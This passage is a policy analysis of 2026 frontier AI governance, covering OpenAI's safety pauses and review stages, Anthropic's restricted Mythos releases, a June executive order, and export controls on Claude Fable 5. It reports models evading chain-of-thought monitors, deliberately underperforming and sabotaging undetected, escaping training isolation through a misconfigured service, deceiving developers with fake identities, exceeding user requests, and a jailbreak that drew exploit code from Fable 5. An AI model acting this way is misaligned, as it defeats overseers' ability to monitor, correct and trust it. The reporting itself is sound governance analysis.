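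The promise was also voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* included practices that went beyond legal requirements. A regulator probably could not have enforced a halt promised only in that document.

### The developer as judge

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, decided that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model within a month. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

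The best argument for this arrangement is speed. OpenAI made its conclusion public overnight and paused some work at once. A regulator would first have had to learn of the problem, gain access to the model and find people able to repeat the tests. OpenAI also knew far more than any outsider about how Astra worked and where its own systems were weak.

OpenAI disclosed much of this, including unflattering results. Monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for a policy based on capability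 tests, because a model that can hide its ability can also hide that it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI stressed that Astra did these things mostly under instruction, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

Outside opinion on the August pause was fairly favourable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the pause could guide how later safety concerns are handled. She said companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom called the effort legitimate and argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including the head of safety systems. Freedman also said that how long such efforts last and how strong they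 are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

The need to act quickly is a reason to let the developer start a hold, but a much weaker reason to let the developer end one. By late August the urgent part was over, so an outside body could have examined the evidence while the restrictions stayed in place. That would have delayed the release and made defenders wait longer for the model.

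OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems rather than solve its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests. The AI Security Institute published less favorable results on September 28. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed aware of being in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Both sets of results can be correct, since the tests differ, but the public did not see the institute's results until more than three weeks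 after the release.

The other objection concerns money, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Each company may have been right about its own models, but two rivals under similar pressure reached opposite conclusions about pausing within a week, and neither needed a public authority to agree. Both went through a federal review, but it was voluntary and the government had not published its details. By August 10, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), but they had not passed one.

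OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* while applying it. A company has good reasons to update a policy that has turned out to be incomplete, and the August changes seem to have made OpenAI's practice stricter. But OpenAI can also loosen the policy. The existing text already lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

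### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that after the release, at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement looked difficult. Then, on September 20, one of OpenAI's models escaped again.

During a training task that involved searching for information, the model used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert counted as urgent, the company far exceeded the 30 minutes it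 had set in August for such alerts. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks at two independent network layers.

During this pause, on September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said in a statement that it was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

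These are failures of behaviour, and the *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for deception. It lists a tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, and requires the safeguards on a High or Critical model to withstand that tendency. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI within weeks of each other, and the company judged only one fit for release because of how they behaved. A law that set safeguards by ability alone could easily treat two such models the same.

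The word "scrapped" overstates the decision, because OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. The weights therefore remained in the company and in use. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the public has to take the company's word that it will do this work without another breach. He also expects that competitors who are behind would have strong reasons to release such a model.

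### Safety cases and reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved the model, proposed that developers should have to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework to put it into practice.

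OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, divides a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without a connection to the internet and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of this isolation. When staff begin to use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and before it happens, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Outside testers examine the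 most capable models before public release.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, introduced on November 9 according to OpenAI's *Safety* page. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models also stops. In September, Control Room would have shortened only any delay between the decision to stop the work and the actual stop.

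The most useful change for later law may be that isolation no longer depends on a model reaching Critical. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest duties during development depended on a finding, or at least a forecast, about a particular model. Under the November arrangements, all frontier training is isolated from the start, which gives some protection if a model crosses the threshold before anyone notices. Capability tests can then guide decisions about wider use, which are less urgent.

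The reviews remain internal. The Safety Advisory Group may check a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but the outside testers have no veto. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

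## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and release to selected users first

OpenAI applied restricted interim access to part of a model when it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber features. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each applied it to a whole model. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June because the White House asked it to. No law required either company to do so.

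### What Anthropic knew beforehand

Anthropic seems to have learned how good Mythos Preview was at hacking only by testing it. The model improved most at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw to break into a system. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never built one on its own. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it had built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built one 181 times when the team repeated the experiment.

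According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), almost every success counted in that number relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. But the model still beat its predecessors after the testers removed those two flaws. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also found a major advance in exploit development.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way into software overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a full attack. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions for six weeks when the company announced on April 7 that it would limit the release to selected users.

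### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

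The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. Partners used the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, so Anthropic could cut off a partner without recovering any weights. Anthropic monitored use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious exchanges, because defenders often need to write attacks to test their own systems. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on choosing the right partners.

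Anthropic set no end date for the limited release. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer similarly capable models once it had better safeguards. On October 6, six months after the launch, it announced that members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger, standing programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

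### How a head start is meant to work

A software flaw is dangerous from the time an attacker can find it until users install a patch. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can look for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. After they find one, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it privately to the program's maintainers, who have to write a patch, and then users have to install it. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

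Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, but write that attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

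The length of the head start depends on competitors. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a model that was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. That model became generally available 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is only slightly longer than the usual waiting period before disclosing a single flaw.

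This comparison understates defenders' head start. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete attack on its own, and the company released it with filters against misuse. So attackers did not get the equivalent of an unguarded Mythos Preview in July. Still, defenders would have been unwise to plan on a full year's head start.

### How many flaws defenders repaired

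Anthropic said in its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. By May 22, reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

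Most of those reports were still within the 90-day period, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The figures were not much better in September. Writing for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings of all severities, only 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, or 1.6% of all findings, and Garrity could not explain the discrepancy.

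That percentage is a harsh measure because many of the findings are minor or unconfirmed. A fairer measure is that maintainers had fixed about 9% of the 2,298 flaws the ledger lists as reported or fixed. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

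In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's evidence on exploits does not settle that dispute, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, but withholding them prevents outsiders from checking most of its results.

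The restricted release probably lasted long enough to help companies that had their own code and the staff to repair it, but it was too short for much open-source software. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. A longer restriction would do little for volunteers without more people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic initially committed $100 million in credits for using the restricted model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The backlog of unpatched flaws is also a risk, because anyone who stole the list would not need the model to find them.

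### The executive order of June 2

On the day Anthropic expanded its programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides which models are covered. The definition concerns only cyber ability, so being able to help build a biological weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

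The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The 30 days come before release to these partners, which may be earlier than release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

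The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. A draft in May had already ruled out such a requirement. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the same draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

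The order binds agencies but not developers, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty for not taking part, but warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls the order "voluntary in form". Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 24 the White House was urging Meta to submit its models, as other companies had.

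The order also provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the clearinghouse works, it would be a more direct remedy than delaying release for the shortage that Project Glasswing exposed.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke with Sam Altman on June 24 and wanted to ensure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

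OpenAI had been treating models as High for cybersecurity since February, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, was below Critical. The request therefore did not follow from a new finding under the company's own policy.

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved them one by one. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. In Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company says it supplied names and officials gave feedback. These accounts are compatible with a government veto, but OpenAI did not say outright that there was one.

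During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* cites a source who said on July 7 that the administration had given the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
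| Origin of the limit | Anthropic's own decision | White House request |
| First outside users | Just over 50 organisations | About 20 organisations |
| Choice of users | Anthropic | OpenAI, with government approval or feedback |
| Permitted work | Cybersecurity | General use, with filters against misuse |
| Stated condition for wider release | Stronger safeguards, for later models of similar ability | None; OpenAI hoped for "the coming weeks" |
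| What followed | A standing access programme after six months | General release after 13 days |

The two-week GPT-5.6 preview gave the government time to run tests and OpenAI time to adjust its filters. It can't have given defenders much of a head start, because two weeks is too short for most of the repairs that Project Glasswing was meant to allow.

### The framework after August

The administration said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on August 4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, *‘Baffling’: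 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

Public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define these terms. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and several parts of the administration share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on access by the company's own staff.

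A review just before launch suits a decision about release, but it is late for a dangerous ability that appears during training. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before its announcement, so much of that use would have come before such a review began. Limits on staff access are useful, but they would apply only once the review had started.

Excluding open-weight models is also hard to justify on security grounds, since a developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. Some smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains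 hidden* (2026).

### Government choice of customers

OpenAI complied with the GPT-5.6 process but objected to it. It did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default", because such control keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to general release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

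Critics were more worried about officials' power. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies and shut out others.

The government has a reason to be involved, since it may know of threats to a prospective customer that OpenAI does not. Letting the developer choose the first users also has problems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Project Glasswing, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic may well have chosen them because so much of the world depends on their software, but an outsider can't tell whether it turned down equally suitable applicants. Publishing the selection criteria would help in both cases, and the government could do so without revealing its classified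 tests.

### A request that works as an order

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

That description of the June 2 order is correct, but it leaves out OpenAI's position at the time. Two weeks before the preview, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was already working with officials by then, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But a company that has just seen this happen to a rival has a strong reason to agree to a "request".

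The informality also weakens companies' legal protection. A company can usually challenge a formal order in court, and the agency has to identify the law that allows it. If the company agrees to a request, there may be no decision for a court to review. A statutory power to delay a release briefly, with written reasons and a right of appeal, might protect companies better, even though it would restrict them more on paper.

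### Excluded firms and countries

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme had reached about 200 organisations. Organisations from 14 countries friendly to the United States joined in June, according to a Financial Times list cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The list includes India, Japan and much of western Europe, but no country in Africa or Latin America.

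People outside the programme still benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. Anthropic chose many of the new partners for this reason, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But patches to other organisations' software don't help a hospital that has its own old software. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from flaws that were known but not yet widely patched. Organisations that install updates slowly could therefore be worse off for a while.

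### When restricted access should end

Neither company stated a measurable condition for ending the restriction. Anthropic was waiting for "far stronger safeguards", and the administration did not publish the criteria GPT-5.6 had to meet. A developer might reasonably reply that any fixed date would have been a guess, because nobody could have known in April how long repairs would take or how soon a rival would catch up.

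A law could still make the decision to restrict release less open-ended by requiring the developer to name a test that its safeguards must pass, and to justify the restriction again if it lasts beyond, say, 60 days. If the restriction instead lasted until maintainers had patched most of the known flaws, it could continue for years at the rate in Anthropic's ledger. The law would also need to let the restriction end early if a rival releases an equally capable model, because after that it would mostly keep the tool from defenders.

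## The export-control order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two weeks before the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models that customers were already using. Unlike the request to OpenAI, the order carried legal penalties, and it took a model out of public use within hours.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

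Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

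On the evening of June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on June 12 giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

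Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals in any country, including its own employees, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

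Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 from July 1.

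### A failed safeguard rather than a new ability

Anthropic knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking, so it had put strong safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Training had produced no capability that Anthropic didn't know about, so the surprise was about what the public could get out of the model.

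Even that surprise may have been small, because Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered the bypass far more serious and said it made a cyber weapon operable.

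If a law had already imposed duties on models above a certain level of cyber ability, its effect here would have depended on whether ability was measured with or without safeguards. Without safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. If that model was above the threshold, it was above it at launch, so Amazon's report would have triggered no new duties. With safeguards, Fable 5 could have been below the threshold on June 10 and above it two days later, although its weights had not changed.

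A workable law would probably depend on both what a model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards work. The model's ability without safeguards would determine what protection the developer must provide, and a serious failure of that protection would trigger a separate duty to report and repair it. The duty should cover only serious failures because Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak could lead to a recall, hardly any advanced model could stay on the market.

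Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

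Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether a government should control only models that add to what adversaries can already do, or any model with a sensitive ability. The broader approach could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late. But this argument only weakly supports the June order if older models, one of them Chinese, could already do what alarmed officials.

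### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through published regulations, which exporters check to see whether their product, customer and destination require a licence. The bureau can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

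Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds that the use of such letters is not new. The department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

Lutnick cited two provisions:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.
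- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act** authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also covered civilians from countries such as Canada.

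The other provision, section 4817, requires an interagency and public-notice process for identifying an emerging technology. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had completed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was explaining how the bureau issues "is informed" letters in general. That does not show that the department can skip the steps in section 4817 when it relies on that section.

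### Whether a model is controlled technology

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a recipe for a controlled chemical. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified which item Anthropic's models were required to develop, produce or use. The firm believes this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

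Model weights would be a better fit for an export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. In the short term, it could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The United States briefly had a published rule on this, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended export controls to model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have "stifled American innovation", and adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a much broader control than the rule's on two models from one company. If the rule had still been in force, the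 department would have had a public basis for controlling the weights of a model like Mythos 5, but not for stopping customers from sending it questions.

Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could be the controlled technology. Working attack code might well count as information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools that the regulations cover. This theory matches the government's concern better than the others, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

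### Whether answering a remote user is an export

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". To apply the order to ordinary users, the department had to treat answering a question as releasing the model or sending it abroad.

The agency's own earlier opinions mostly support the opposite view. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, which is the check Anthropic could not perform in June. A 2011 opinion applied similar reasoning to foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers.

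The closest comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who use a program on someone else's server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". The government could cite that remark, since an AI model can send a user technical knowledge that an ordinary program wouldn't. That argument would also depend on what a particular answer contained.

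Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rest of the government's likely case. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's replies but not its weights, architecture or source code.

The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which they train another model on its replies. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. With enough effort, a programmer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so the risk is a better reason to limit and monitor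 heavy use than to ban a single question from a student in Toronto.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would address the problem more directly by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many legislators saw a gap in existing law. But an unfinished bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes restate powers that an agency already has.

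Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which exempts published software. This exemption does not clearly cover Fable 5, because the public could use the model but not obtain a copy. But the government would have had trouble raising that objection, because if letting people use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public for three days. The exemption would have been much less help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

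The department had a reasonable claim over the weights, an arguable one over some of the model's answers, and a weak one over ordinary use of the model.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The court therefore did not rule on either of the government's novel claims.

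Officials have kept the option of using export controls this way again. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the voluntary review process in the June 2 executive order. That prospect may pressure companies to take part. The government does not normally publish such letters, so the public might not learn of another one.

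### Diversion, fair process and political motive

The government's case begins with a real danger. Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, and Anthropic had described the models' hacking abilities as exceptional. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

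Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

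Other critics suspected that the administration was punishing the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. In that separate dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". But an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

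Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Kahn also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

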